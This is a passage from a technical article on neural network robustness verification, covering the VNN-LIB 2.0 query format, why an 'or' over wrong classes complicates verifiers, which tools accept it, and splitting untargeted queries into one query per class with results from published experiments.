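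Without a grammar, developers had to use existing parsers as their reference. According to its documentation, *vnnlib*, a Python parser for version 1.0, can read everything that an example parser for VNN-COMP could read, and more. CAISAR, a tool that generates queries from more abstract specifications, has a general VNN-LIB driver and a separate driver for the verifier PyRAT.

### What changes in VNN-LIB 2.0

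Version 2.0 came out in December 2025, when Daggitt (2025), in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*, announced a formal grammar and semantics along with parsers in several languages. The untargeted query now looks like this:

```
(declare-network classifier
  (declare-input  X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [3]))

(assert (>= X[0] 0.7))
(assert (<= X[0] 1.0))
(assert (>= X[1] 0.2))
(assert (<= X[1] 0.6))

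(assert (or (>= Y[1] Y[0])
            (>= Y[2] Y[0])))
```

A complete file starts with a version number line, which Roy and colleagues omit from their short examples. The targeted query replaces the last assertion with two, one for `(>= Y[2] Y[0])` and one for `(>= Y[2] Y[1])`.

The file now declares the network, with a name and the shape of its inputs and outputs. X and Y are tensors, which are arrays with any number of dimensions, and square brackets select single elements. A query must give one index for every dimension. Many exported models have an extra leading dimension for processing several images at once, so if the output shape is [1,3], the logit of class 3 is Y[0,2]. The type checker rejects an index outside the declared shape, so if a user forgets that numbering starts at zero, it rejects Y[0,3] for class 3 but accepts Y[0,2] for class 2.

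The word `real` after each name is the number type. Computers run networks in floating-point arithmetic, while many verifiers reason about exact real numbers, and version 1.0 had no way to specify which to use for a query. In version 2.0, `real` explicitly permits the verifier to use exact arithmetic, and the user accepts that the result may not hold for the network as it runs. With a type such as `float64`, the query is about the rounded computation. For the tie at ε = 0.15, a query for Y[2] > Y[0] is unsatisfiable with `real` but satisfiable with `float64`, because rounding puts class 3 ahead at (0.75, 0.55).

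The formal semantics settles the dispute over safe and unsafe outputs by specifying that the assertions describe the input the verifier should look for. Roy and colleagues also formalised the standard in Agda, a proof assistant, to check that it is consistent.

The grammar has "and" and "or" but no "not" or implication, so users can't write the robustness property and put "not" in front of it. They have to negate it by hand, as in the derivation of the untargeted condition. Both "and" and "or" need at least two operands, so the grammar doesn't allow older competition files that wrap each inequality in its own "and", as in `(and (>= Y_1 Y_0))`. A two-class network has only one wrong class, so its untargeted condition is a single inequality without an "or", identical to the targeted condition.

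The Python parser for the new version, *VNN-LIB Python* on PyPI, can rewrite any combination of "and" and "or" as a single "or" of "and"s, and can convert queries to the format used in earlier competitions. The package's version numbers don't match the language's, since releases numbered 1.0 read VNN-LIB 2.0, and reading VNN-LIB 1.0 requires release 0.0.1. In the announcement, Daggitt also mentions a set of named sublanguages, since a verifier may support only part of the full language, and a standard command for verifiers to report their capabilities.

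## Why an "or" is harder for a verifier than an "and", and which verifiers accept one

Replacing "and" with "or" in an output condition changes the shape of the region the verifier has to search for a counterexample. Solvers for linear constraints handle an "and" directly but have to split an "or" into separate cases.

### Half-spaces and what lies between them

If the K logits are the coordinates of a point, the inequality y_3 ≥ y_1 describes a half-space, which is everything on one side of the plane y_3 = y_1. A point satisfies several inequalities joined by "and" when it lies in the intersection of their half-spaces. This intersection is convex, meaning that it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. Linear programming, the standard method for solving linear constraints, works on such regions.

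An "or" gives the union of the half-spaces, which is not convex. In the example, the logits (0.5, 0.7, −1.1) belong to class 2 and (0.5, −1.3, 0.9) belong to class 3, so both satisfy the untargeted condition for true class 1. Their midpoint, (0.5, −0.3, −0.1), is the network's output at the centre of the ball. It belongs to class 1, so it does not satisfy the condition.

When a region isn't convex, a solver can often work with the smallest convex region that contains it. This is no help here, because the smallest convex region containing both half-spaces is the entire space. To see why, take any logits (y_1, y_2, y_3) and a number t at least as large as both y_1 − y_2 and y_1 − y_3. Define

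p = (y_1, y_2 + t, y_3 − t) and q = (y_1, y_2 − t, y_3 + t).

Class 2 scores at least as high as class 1 in p, and class 3 scores at least as high as class 1 in q. The midpoint of p and q is (y_1, y_2, y_3), so every point lies between a point of one half-space and a point of the other. The example above uses t = 1. With more classes, the same argument works if the other logits stay unchanged.

In the untargeted case, every logit vector that violates the "or" is the midpoint of two that satisfy it. A linear constraint that holds at two points also holds at their midpoint, so one that holds for every vector satisfying the "or" holds everywhere and excludes nothing. Therefore, no set of linear constraints on the logits alone, joined by "and", can replace the "or".

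Constraints that also use information about the ball can do better. At ε = 0.2, the margin y_1 − y_2 is at most 1.3 and y_1 − y_3 is at most 1.2. If either margin is zero or negative, then

(y_1 − y_2)/1.3 + (y_1 − y_3)/1.2 ≤ 1,

because one fraction is at most 0 and the other at most 1. At the centre, the margins of 0.8 and 0.6 give about 1.12, so this constraint excludes the centre. But it weakens quickly as the number of classes grows. With ten classes there are nine fractions and the limit is 8, so a point passes even if every margin is at 85% of its maximum.

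### What a linear solver does with an "or"

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) uses the simplex method, the best-known algorithm for linear programming, to decide whether a conjunction of linear constraints has a solution. For each inequality, the method introduces a new variable with a bound. For example, y_3 ≥ y_1 becomes b_3 = y_3 − y_1 with b_3 ≥ 0. It then adjusts the variables step by step until all are within their bounds. If one is out of bounds and no other variable can move in the direction that would help, there is no solution.

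The solver enforces all bounds at the same time, so including both b_2 ≥ 0 and b_3 ≥ 0 in the untargeted query would require both wrong classes to score at least as high as class 1. With neither bound, there is no output condition, so the centre of the ball counts as a solution. The solver therefore has to split the query into cases, trying one bound and then the other.

Complete verifiers need case splits even for targeted queries, because every ReLU contains an "or": h = ReLU(z) means "z ≥ 0 and h = z, or z ≤ 0 and h = 0". Linear constraints alone can be solved in polynomial time, as *An SMT-Based Approach for Verifying Binarized Neural Networks* (2020) explains, but piecewise-linear constraints such as ReLUs make the problem hard. Once the solver has chosen a case for each ReLU and picked a wrong class, the remaining constraints are linear and joined only by "and".

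In the example, the first ReLU is active throughout both balls, and the second can be active or zero. Two wrong classes and two ReLU cases make four linear programs:

| Wrong class | Second ReLU | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | zero | no solution | no solution |
| 2 | active | no solution | no solution |
| 3 | zero | no solution | only (0.7, 0.5), a tie |
| 3 | active | no solution | for example (0.7, 0.6) |

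A targeted search for either class needs only the two rows for that class.

General-purpose solvers for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) accept any combination of "and" and "or". Inside them, a SAT solver, which handles true-or-false logic, chooses among the alternatives, and a second solver checks the resulting linear constraints. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) points out that with one "or" per ReLU, the number of calls to the simplex method can grow exponentially with the number of ReLUs.

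Reluplex postpones these splits. It allows a ReLU's input and output to disagree temporarily, tries to repair the pair by changing one of the two values, and splits only after working on the same pair five times. Katz and colleagues compared it with four SMT solvers and Gurobi, a commercial solver for linear and mixed-integer programs, on eight simple properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each. With a four-hour time limit, Reluplex solved all eight properties and Gurobi solved three. Two of the SMT solvers solved two each, and the others solved none. Gurobi solved properties quickly when it could avoid case splits, but otherwise timed out. All eight properties were satisfiable, so the comparison does not cover proofs of unsatisfiability.

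A verifier can handle hundreds of ReLUs and still reject an "or" between two logits, because it treats ReLUs specially. Reluplex has built-in rules for ReLUs, but these rules work on conjunctions. Katz and colleagues leave any other "or" to a SAT engine around the core procedure. An implementation that lacks this engine, or doesn't expose it to the user, accepts only constraints joined by "and".

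### Proofs need every class, counterexamples need one

To prove robustness, the verifier must rule out all K − 1 wrong classes, or 9 for a digit classifier and 999 for one with 1,000 classes. In the table above, the proof at ε = 0.1 requires all four linear programs to fail.

An "or" makes a counterexample easier to find, since any wrong class will do. At ε = 0.2, a solver that starts with class 3 finishes after one linear program, while one that starts with class 2 has to rule out two linear programs first. Adding another wrong class to the "or" can turn an unsatisfiable query into a satisfiable one, but never the reverse.

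Katz and colleagues tested the robustness of one of the collision-avoidance networks around five inputs, each at five radii. The network chooses among five advisories, so each test has four wrong answers to consider. Around one input, Reluplex found counterexamples at the three largest radii in 24 to 239 seconds, but needed 609 seconds to prove robustness at the next smaller radius, 0.025. Around another input, the network was robust at every radius. Proving this took 6 seconds at radius 0.01 and 14,560 seconds (about four hours) at radius 0.1. Katz and colleagues give no times for targeted searches on the same inputs, so we can't tell how much of the time is due to the "or".

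An "or" doesn't change the computational complexity class of a query. Katz and colleagues prove that deciding a query is already NP-complete when its constraints are linear and joined by "and". For an NP-complete problem, a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, but nobody knows an algorithm that always finds one in polynomial time. The proof translates 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem, into a neural network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, such as "A or B or not C", and the problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true.

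The translation has one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. For each clause, the network computes

1 − ReLU(1 − (q_1 + q_2 + q_3)),

where q is x for a variable and 1 − x for a negated one. The result is 1 if at least one part of the clause is true, and 0 if all three are false. With n clauses, the results add up to n exactly when the whole formula is true.

The inputs of a network can take any value from 0 to 1, so the construction also has to exclude the values in between. The extra ReLUs that Katz and colleagues add for this purpose don't work as printed, since they let x = 0.5 through. The repair is simple. The function

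g(x) = ReLU(0.25 − x) + ReLU(x − 0.75)

equals 0.25 at x = 0 and x = 1, and is smaller everywhere in between. Let y_k be the sum of the clause results minus the shortfall 0.25 − g(x) for each input, and let y_c be the constant n. Then y_k can never exceed n, and it reaches n only if every input is 0 or 1 and every clause is true. The formula therefore has a solution exactly when y_k ≥ y_c somewhere in the L-infinity ball of radius 0.5 around (0.5, ..., 0.5).

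A targeted query with a single inequality is already NP-hard because of the ReLUs. An untargeted query amounts to at most K − 1 such queries, so it is still NP-complete. In practice, though, the factor of K − 1 may determine whether the verifier finishes before the time limit.

### Verifiers that propagate sets

Many verifiers push the ball of inputs through the network one layer at a time to obtain a set that contains every output the network can produce from those inputs. Only then do they compare this set with the output condition.

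The simplest such set is a box, with a lower and an upper bound for each value. In the example at ε = 0.1, h1 lies between 0.3 and 0.7 and h2 between 0 and 0.3, which gives these bounds for the logits:

- y1 from 0.3 to 0.7
- y2 from −0.5 to 0.1
- y3 from −0.3 to 0.1

The lowest possible y1 is above the highest possible y2 and y3. One pass through the network has ruled out both wrong classes.

At ε = 0.2 the box is too loose. The lower bound on y1 drops to 0.1, while y2 and y3 can each reach 0.3 as far as the box shows. A more precise method keeps track of how the values depend on the inputs. The input to the second ReLU ranges from −0.3 to 0.4, and on that interval the ReLU never rises above the straight line between its two end points:

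h2 ≤ (4/7)(x1 + x2 − 0.9).

Substituting this into the margin over class 2 gives

y1 − y2 ≥ (10.7 − x1 − 15·x2)/7.

The right-hand side is smallest at (1.0, 0.6), where it equals 0.1, so y2 is less than y1 everywhere in the ball. The untargeted condition therefore reduces to y3 ≥ y1. The margin y1 − y3 is exactly 2(x1 − x2) − 0.4, which falls to −0.2 at (0.7, 0.6), so this input is a counterexample.

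The "or" causes little trouble here because a set avoids a union of half-spaces exactly when it avoids each half-space. The verifier computes the set once and then tests each class separately. These tests take little computation for a zonotope, which is a centre plus a sum of line segments that each extend equally far in both directions. The smallest margin over a class is the margin at the centre minus the sum of the largest reductions that the segments can cause. A star set is a more flexible shape whose coefficients obey linear constraints, and each test on it is a linear program.

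With this approach, an "and" can be harder to check than an "or". Suppose the set of outputs is the line segment from (0, 1, 3) to (3, 1, 0), and the question is whether class 2 ever has the largest logit. Class 2 matches or beats class 1 only in the first third of the segment, and class 3 only in the last third, so the segment meets both half-spaces but not their intersection. A verifier that tests the two inequalities separately can't rule out class 2. To do that, it has to test them together, for example with a linear program.

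The "or" takes little computation unless several classes remain to be ruled out after the first pass. If they do, the verifier has to split the ball or the ReLUs into cases, and a split that helps to rule out one class may do little for another. α,β-CROWN, for example, tightens its bounds by gradient ascent and then splits further where necessary. A class ruled out on the whole ball is also ruled out on every part of it, so the verifier doesn't need to check that class again.

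### Which verifiers accept an "or"

Tool support has changed, so the following table gives a date for each entry. SMT-based verifiers and mixed-integer solvers search for a solution to the constraints. Mixed-integer programs are linear programs in which some variables must be whole numbers, and a variable restricted to 0 or 1 can represent a choice. The information on the last six tools comes from *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

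| Verifier | Date | Method | Output conditions | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reluplex | 2017 | simplex method extended to ReLUs | "and" in the core procedure; "or" through a surrounding SAT engine | Katz and colleagues |
| Marabou | 2020 | SMT-based successor of Reluplex | "and"; no easy way to write an "or" | Guidotti and colleagues |
| Marabou 2.0 | 2024 | SMT-based, with bound propagation | "and", and an "or" of "and"s | Wu and colleagues |
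| ERAN | 2020 | set propagation, then a mixed-integer solver | any wrong class only | Guidotti and colleagues |
| MIPVerify | 2020 | mixed-integer programming | one chosen class or any wrong class | Guidotti and colleagues |
| α,β-CROWN | 2025 | linear bound propagation with case splits, on GPUs | "or" of "and"s | Kaulen and colleagues |
| NeuralSAT | 2025 | SAT-style search with bounds from set propagation | "or" of "and"s | Kaulen and colleagues |
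| PyRAT | 2025 | zonotopes, with splits on inputs or ReLUs | "or" of "and"s | Kaulen and colleagues |
| CORA | 2025 | zonotopes on GPUs, with splits on inputs and neurons | "or" of "and"s | Kaulen and colleagues |
| NNV | 2025 | random search for counterexamples, then star sets | "or" of "and"s | Kaulen and colleagues |
| nnenum | 2025 | star sets at several levels of precision | "or" of "and"s | Kaulen and colleagues |

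The entries for the 2025 competition tools are based on the format of the queries the tools received. They don't show how each tool processes an "or" internally, or whether it handles a complicated one well.

Marabou's developers added disjunctions between the 2020 and 2024 entries. According to Wu and colleagues, the first version supported only ReLU and maximum constraints. Version 2.0 has a constraint type for an "or" of "and"s, and Marabou can produce proof certificates for queries that contain it. Marabou's *Disjunction Constraint Example*, an undated documentation page, uses an "or" to require each input pixel to be 0 or 1. Vehicle, a higher-level specification language, uses Marabou as its default verifier because Marabou accepts a wider range of constraints than more specialised tools.

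How the early tools work largely explains which searches they offered. ERAN computes a set of outputs and checks whether any class might score higher than the true one, so an untargeted search is the natural default. Marabou solves constraints, and a targeted search gives it constraints joined by "and". If a verifier accepts only "and", a user can still get an untargeted answer by running a targeted search for each wrong class.

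### An experiment with a different question for each verifier

Guidotti and colleagues ran Marabou, ERAN and MIPVerify on the same networks, but could not give all three the same query because the tools differ in what they support. They wanted to know whether pruning, which removes parts of a trained network, makes verification easier. Weight pruning sets individual connections to zero, while neuron pruning removes whole neurons along with their connections.

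Guidotti and colleagues trained two architectures with three hidden layers each, one with 112 hidden neurons and one with 224, to classify handwritten digits and, separately, pictures of clothing. For each combination of architecture and dataset, they tested the unpruned network and, at three strengths of pruning, a neuron-pruned version, a weight-pruned version and a version with only the special training that precedes neuron pruning, which makes 40 networks in all. The radius was ε = 0.1, and each search had a time limit of 600 seconds.

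To select 20 test images, they ran a simple gradient attack on every version of a network and kept images on which it succeeded against all versions or none. ERAN and MIPVerify then ran one untargeted search per image, 20 for each network.

Guidotti and colleagues used Marabou to run 19 targeted searches per network. On images where the attack had succeeded, Marabou searched for the class that the attack had found. They used only one image where the attack had failed, and had Marabou search for each of the nine wrong classes in turn, which accounts for nine of the 19 searches.

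The table gives the number of searches each tool completed on the unpruned networks and on those with the strongest neuron pruning. The last row gives the totals for all 40 networks.

| Network | Marabou (19 targeted) | MIPVerify (20 untargeted) | ERAN (20 untargeted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 112 neurons, unpruned | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Digits, 112 neurons, 75% removed | 18 | 16 | 20 |
| Digits, 224 neurons, unpruned | 0 | 0 | 0 |
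| Digits, 224 neurons, 80% removed | 18 | 14 | 19 |
| Clothing, 112 neurons, unpruned | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Clothing, 112 neurons, 75% removed | 19 | 20 | 20 |
| Clothing, 224 neurons, unpruned | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Clothing, 224 neurons, 80% removed | 0 | 17 | 20 |
| All 40 networks | 95 of 760 | 167 of 800 | 261 of 800 |

Numerical problems caused some of the low counts. On certain heavily pruned networks, Marabou immediately reported "unsatisfiable" and MIPVerify returned values that were not numbers. Guidotti and colleagues counted these cases as timeouts and suspected numerical instability, which MIPVerify's developers confirmed for their tool. Marabou's zero on the larger pruned clothing network is one of these cases.

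The results support the conclusion about pruning, because each tool faced the same kind of query before and after it. On most networks, all three tools completed almost no searches before strong neuron pruning and nearly all afterward. Weight pruning helped less. Guidotti and colleagues suggest that it removes arithmetic but leaves most variables and constraints in place.

The results are much weaker evidence about which tool is best. Marabou's nine searches on the single unattacked image count as nine completed searches, although together they amount to one untargeted question. Marabou also had up to 90 minutes for those nine searches, while ERAN and MIPVerify had ten minutes per image. On the larger digit network with 90% of its weights removed, Marabou completed nine searches and the other two tools completed none, but if those nine searches covered the wrong classes of the one unattacked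 image, Marabou settled only that image.

MIPVerify's task was also harder because Guidotti and colleagues had it look for the nearest adversarial example, so finding one within 0.1 didn't necessarily end the search. The other two tools only had to decide whether one existed.

The same objections apply to the running times. Guidotti and colleagues report that ERAN was consistently faster than Marabou and MIPVerify, and that Marabou was faster than MIPVerify on clothing but slower on digits. But each tool's times cover only the searches it completed, and the tools completed different ones. ERAN's lead over MIPVerify is somewhat better supported than any comparison with Marabou, because ERAN and MIPVerify both ran untargeted searches on the same images.

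With an incomplete version of ERAN that only propagates sets, a search on unpruned networks took about 2 seconds for 112 neurons and 6.5 seconds for 224, even though the condition covered all nine wrong classes.

### One format for every competitor

VNN-COMP avoids this problem by giving all tools the same query file. Under the 2025 rules, a specification was an "or" of "and"s on both the inputs and the outputs. For robustness on a box of inputs, the rules required an "or" that holds if any other class wins. A team whose verifier handled only "and"s therefore had to split the query inside its own tool, and the splitting counted toward the time limit.

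This format covers all the output conditions that have come up so far. A targeted condition is simply an "or" with one alternative.

Eight teams submitted tools in 2025 and one withdrew. α,β-CROWN came first, followed by NeuralSAT, PyRAT, CORA, NNV, nnenum and SobolBox.

Each query in the competition, called an instance, gives every tool the same network, specification and time limit. But the hardware may differ, because each team chose from several cloud machines of equal cost, some with a GPU and some with more processor cores. In 2025 there was no bonus for speed, so a correct answer just before the time limit earned as many points as an immediate one. The ranking reflects how many instances a tool solved correctly, weighted so that each group of related instances counts equally. This is a sounder basis for comparing verifiers than the running times of Guidotti and colleagues, though the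 verifiers might rank differently on targeted searches.

### Nested conditions

A verifier can accept a format without efficiently handling every property written in it. Afzal and colleagues noted that most verifiers are optimised for a plain "and" or a plain "or", and they also looked at properties that need an "and" of "or"s.

One of them is a relaxed form of top-k robustness. A classifier has this property up to k = 3 if, for every input in the ball, at least one of the following is the same as at the centre: the top class, the set of the top two classes, or the set of the top three. A counterexample has to change all three. With ten classes, the top class changes if any of the 9 others scores at least as high, which gives 9 inequalities. The set of the top two changes if any of the 8 classes outside it scores at least as high as either member, which gives 16. The set of the top three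 gives 21 in the same way. The query is therefore an "and" of three "or"s, with 46 inequalities in total.

A tool can rewrite this as an "or" of "and"s by taking one inequality from each group in every possible way. That produces 9 × 16 × 21 = 3,024 alternatives. Many are redundant, but a simple conversion won't remove them. In general, the number of alternatives can grow exponentially with the size of the condition. Afzal and colleagues add that a verifier that checks the alternatives separately can't reuse its results from one when checking another.

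Nesting also interferes with gradient attacks. For a plain "or", an attack can try to raise the score of whichever wrong class is closest to the true one. For an "and" of "or"s, it has to meet several goals at once, and Afzal and colleagues note that standard attacks can't always be applied to such conditions directly. When they can't, the verifier loses its quickest way of finding counterexamples.

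α,β-CROWN had no interface for stating these complex conditions directly when Afzal and colleagues ran their experiments. Marabou did, through Python, but it ran out of memory on many of the larger image networks. Changing a verifier's code requires a detailed understanding of its implementation, and for closed-source tools such as PyRAT it may not be possible at all. Afzal and colleagues instead add layers to the network that compute the condition, which leaves the verifier with a single inequality to check.

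## Asking one query for each wrong class

The untargeted condition is an "or" of K − 1 inequalities. A user can avoid the "or" by running a separate query for each wrong class k, containing the ball and the single inequality y_k ≥ y_c. Together the queries cover the untargeted case, because an input satisfies the "or" exactly when it satisfies at least one of the inequalities.

### The procedure and its verdict

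```
undecided = false
for each class k other than c:
    ask for an input in the ball with y_k >= y_c
    if satisfiable: stop and return the input
    if unknown or out of time: undecided = true
if undecided: report "unknown"
otherwise: report "robust"
```

One satisfiable answer shows that the network is not robust, regardless of the results for the other classes. The loop continues after a timeout because a later class may still yield an adversarial example. Proving robustness requires an "unsatisfiable" answer for every wrong class, so a single timeout prevents a proof.

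Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2020) describe essentially this procedure in *Accelerating Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks Guided by Target Labels*. They point out that it is sound if the verifier is sound and complete if the verifier is complete.

These are the results for the example network:

| ε | Wrong class | Smallest margin | Reached at | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.4 | (1.0, 0.5) | unsatisfiable |
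| 0.1 | 3 | 0.2 | (0.8, 0.5) | unsatisfiable |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.1 | (1.0, 0.6) | unsatisfiable |
| 0.2 | 3 | −0.2 | (0.7, 0.6) | satisfiable |

The verdict is "robust" at ε = 0.1, and at ε = 0.2 the procedure returns an adversarial example classified as class 3. If the query for class 3 at ε = 0.2 had timed out, the verdict would have been "unknown", although the proof for class 2 would still hold.

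### How many queries, and in which order

A proof takes up to K − 1 queries. With 1,000 classes and a ten-minute limit per query, the timeouts can add up to almost seven days.

The order of the classes matters only if an adversarial example exists, because proving robustness requires an answer for every wrong class. The simplest order goes from the highest logit at the centre to the lowest, starting with the runner-up. Gopinath, Katz and colleagues (2017) use this order in *DeepSafe* because their verifier, Reluplex, usually answers satisfiable queries faster than unsatisfiable ones. In the example, this order correctly puts class 3 first.

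But the runner-up at the centre isn't always the class that overtakes the true class c elsewhere in the ball. Wan and colleagues therefore compute bounds on every logit over the whole ball. They start with the wrong class that has the highest upper bound, and drop any class whose upper bound is below the lower bound of c.

At ε = 0.2 this rule doesn't help with the example network, because the two wrong classes tie under interval bounds and neither drops out. Bounds on the margins can rule out class 2 without a query, which leaves only class 3. It is better to sort the classes by the lower bound on the margin, smallest first, and to query only those whose bound is zero or negative.

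The queries are independent, so they can also run in parallel, and the rest can stop as soon as one is found satisfiable. This shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation.

### Putting the margin into the last layer

Margin bounds are better only if the verifier computes them directly. Suppose y_c = h + 1 and y_k = h, where h is a hidden value between 0 and 5. The margin y_c − y_k is always 1. Separate bounds on the logits are y_c ≥ 1 and y_k ≤ 5, and subtracting them gives a margin of at least 1 − 5 = −4. This bound combines h = 0 for one logit with h = 5 for the other, which can't happen for any input.

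The remedy is to subtract the weights before computing any bounds. If the last layer computes y = Wh + b, and W_c is the row of weights for class c, then

y_c − y_k = (W_c − W_k)h + (b_c − b_k).

The margin is now a single output with its own row of weights. In the example with h, the row is 1 − 1 = 0 and the constant is 1, so the bound is exactly 1. *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks* (Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues, 2018) describes a targeted query by such a row with the signs reversed, using 1 for the target class k and −1 for the true class. It then looks for an upper bound on the result, and the network is safe from class k if that bound is below zero.

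With interval bounds, each hidden value that pushes both logits in the same direction makes separate subtraction looser by the width of its range times the smaller of the two absolute weights. Here that is 5 · 1 = 5, the difference between 1 and −4. Hidden values that affect only one of the logits, or push them in opposite directions, add no looseness.

In the example network, no hidden unit pushes two logits in the same direction, so merging the rows doesn't improve the interval bounds. At ε = 0.2, the bound on the margin over class 2 is −0.2 with or without merging. Using bounds in terms of x1 and x2 doesn't help either if the verifier bounds y1 and y2 separately. The bound improves to 0.1 only when the verifier also merges the rows, because y1 and y2 depend on the same inputs.

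*Sound and Complete Verification of Polynomial Networks* (Abad Rocamora, Sahin and colleagues, 2022) studies networks that multiply values together instead of applying ReLUs, and minimises the margin once for each wrong class. For its interval bounds, it still uses the separate subtraction, taking the lower bound of one logit minus the upper bound of the other. Its main method needs bounds on the margin's second derivatives, and it merges the rows when computing those.

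A complete verifier reaches the same answer with or without the merged row, but it may need more case splits if its bounds are loose.

### Sharing work between classes

The bounds on the hidden layers depend on the network and the ball, but not on k. A verifier can compute them once and use them for all K − 1 classes, whereas a script that restarts the verifier for every class recomputes them.

The method of Dvijotham and colleagues takes the hidden-layer bounds as given, then bounds the output using adjustable numbers called multipliers, which it tunes to make the bound as tight as possible. Any multiplier values give a valid bound, so the values found for one class can be the starting point for the next.

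Results that rely on the output condition don't carry over to other queries. In the query for class 2, a verifier may find that a certain combination of active and inactive ReLUs is impossible. If the proof used y_2 ≥ y_1, the combination may still be possible in the query for class 3.

A verifier can also bound all the margins together. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) writes them as one vector with K − 1 entries and checks whether the smallest entry over all inputs in the ball is above zero. The order of the two minimisations doesn't matter:

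min over x of (min over k of (y_c − y_k)) = min over k of (min over x of (y_c − y_k)).

The right-hand side is the per-class procedure. The verifier replaces the network's last layer with one that has a row for each margin, so the network outputs the whole vector of margins. α,β-CROWN bounds these rows in one batch on a GPU. The amount of arithmetic still grows with the number of classes, but the GPU processes the rows in parallel, and they share everything below the last layer.

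### Measured times

Wan and colleagues compared three verifiers (MIPVerify, DeepZ and Neurify) with versions they had modified to check one wrong class at a time. They used the first 100 test images of handwritten digits and three small networks, with two layers of 24 neurons, two of 100 and five of 100. ε ranged from 1 to 11, apparently on the brightness scale from 0 to 255. The table gives some of the running times in seconds. The last column includes the time for sorting the classes.

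| Verifier and network | ε | Original | Per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIPVerify, 2 × 24 | 1 | 84.20 | 2.33 |
| | 5 | 526.75 | 348.49 |
| | 11 | 1,217.51 | 1,211.29 |
| DeepZ, 2 × 100 | 1 | 41.29 | 2.84 |
| | 5 | 43.12 | 41.88 |
| | 11 | 45.56 | 47.96 |
| Neurify, 2 × 100 | 1 | 3.09 | 1.97 |
| | 5 | 56.88 | 63.28 |
| | 11 | 115.57 | 130.22 |

The best result is a 36-fold speed-up for MIPVerify at ε = 1. Wan and colleagues attribute the gain largely to the classes that their bounds rule out in advance, while the original MIPVerify treats all nine wrong classes the same. Stopping early can't explain the gain, because 96 of the 99 correctly classified images were robust, so the search could end at an adversarial example for at most three. A joint query could leave the same classes out of its "or", but the experiment didn't test this. The speed-up is therefore better evidence for filtering the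 classes first than for splitting the query.

As ε grows, the bounds rule out fewer classes and the advantage disappears. At large ε, almost all the time DeepZ loses is spent sorting. The per-class version of Neurify was up to 24% slower than the original on the two larger networks. Wan and colleagues suggest that such slowdowns occur because each query does not reuse intermediate results from earlier ones.

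The per-class version of Neurify often proved a few more images robust, for example 49 instead of 44 on the smallest network at ε = 7. Neurify stops after a fixed number of refinement steps, and the extra proofs seem more likely to come from restarting that count for each class than from the order of the classes. Wan and colleagues credit the order with keeping Neurify below the limit, but a proof has to cover every class, whatever order they are checked in.

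All three verifiers date from before 2021, and there appear to be no comparable measurements for current ones. A verifier that already shares its hidden-layer bounds and handles the margins in a batch would probably gain much less from the change.

### Targeted robustness as a result in its own right

When a joint query times out, the user usually learns only that the answer is "unknown". The per-class procedure also leaves a list of the classes that the verifier has ruled out, which can be useful. Gopinath and colleagues give the example of a traffic-light classifier in a car, where mistaking green for yellow may be tolerable but mistaking red for green must never happen. They define a network as having targeted robustness on a region if it assigns no input there to one particular wrong class.

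DeepSafe, an early attempt to prove such guarantees, also chose the regions automatically. It grouped inputs with known labels by distance and kept splitting groups with mixed labels until each group had only one label. Each group became a region around its centre, with the average distance of its members as the radius. DeepSafe then gave Reluplex one query per wrong class, using the pairwise condition.

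The regions were L1 balls instead of L-infinity balls. For the aircraft collision-avoidance network ACAS Xu, Gopinath and colleagues grouped the inputs by L2 distance, which Reluplex can't encode, so they verified the L1 ball of the same radius. The inequality they cite to justify this is printed the wrong way round, but the L1 ball does fit inside the L2 ball. Any counterexample in the L1 ball is therefore also in the L2 ball, but a proof for the L1 ball covers only part of the L2 ball, about 5% of its volume with five inputs.

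From about 2.7 million inputs, the method produced 7,100 groups with more than one member. Reluplex checked the 40 densest, with a limit of 12 hours each:

- On 18 it refuted all four wrong advisories.
- On 9 it refuted some of them and timed out on the rest.
- On 3 it timed out on all of them.
- On 6 it found counterexamples.

The paper does not account for the remaining four. In the nine partly solved regions, separate queries settled some of the wrong classes, whereas a joint query would have timed out. The developers of ACAS Xu accepted only counterexamples that shared certain speed and heading values with nearby inputs that the network classified correctly. This restriction ruled out every counterexample in two of the six regions that had them. The developers confirmed the examples in the other four but considered them borderline cases of little importance.

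On handwritten digits, Reluplex checked ten regions against nine wrong classes each and found counterexamples for 88 of the 90 combinations. In the other two, the wrong class had the lowest score at the region's centre. Gopinath and colleagues don't say whether Reluplex refuted these two or timed out.

To get a full list of this kind, the user has to let the procedure continue after the first satisfiable answer.

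### Tools that split the property automatically

Writing nine queries per image by hand is tedious, and it is easy to lose track of the answers. Several tools take the property as input, generate the queries and combine the results.

CAISAR lets the user write that y_c ≥ y_j for every class j other than c. *The CAISAR Platform* (Alberti, Bobot and colleagues, 2025) describes how CAISAR extends Why3, a program verification platform that breaks specifications into separate logical goals. CAISAR can send these goals to nine verification tools. An earlier description, *CAISAR* (2022), mentions dividing a problem into subproblems, with an answer at each step.

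A change to CAISAR's test files shows this splitting on a network with five classes. Before the change, PyRAT received one query per data record, with an "or" of four inequalities. Afterwards it received four queries with one inequality each, as Marabou already did. The property in these tests allows ties, but the queries use ≥, so the check is slightly stricter than the property.

Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer (2021) present DNNV, a framework that translates a property for any of 13 verifiers. It negates the property, rewrites the negation as an "or" of "and"s, and creates one verification problem for each "and". The original property holds only if it holds in all of these problems. With ten classes, a robustness property becomes nine problems, one for each wrong class.

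A property that looks more complicated may need fewer queries. One of their examples, for a clothing classifier, requires that whenever the network's output is "coat", "pullover" scores at least as high as "sneaker". A counterexample is an input where "coat" has the highest score and "pullover" scores below "sneaker". These inequalities must all hold at once, so a single query is enough.

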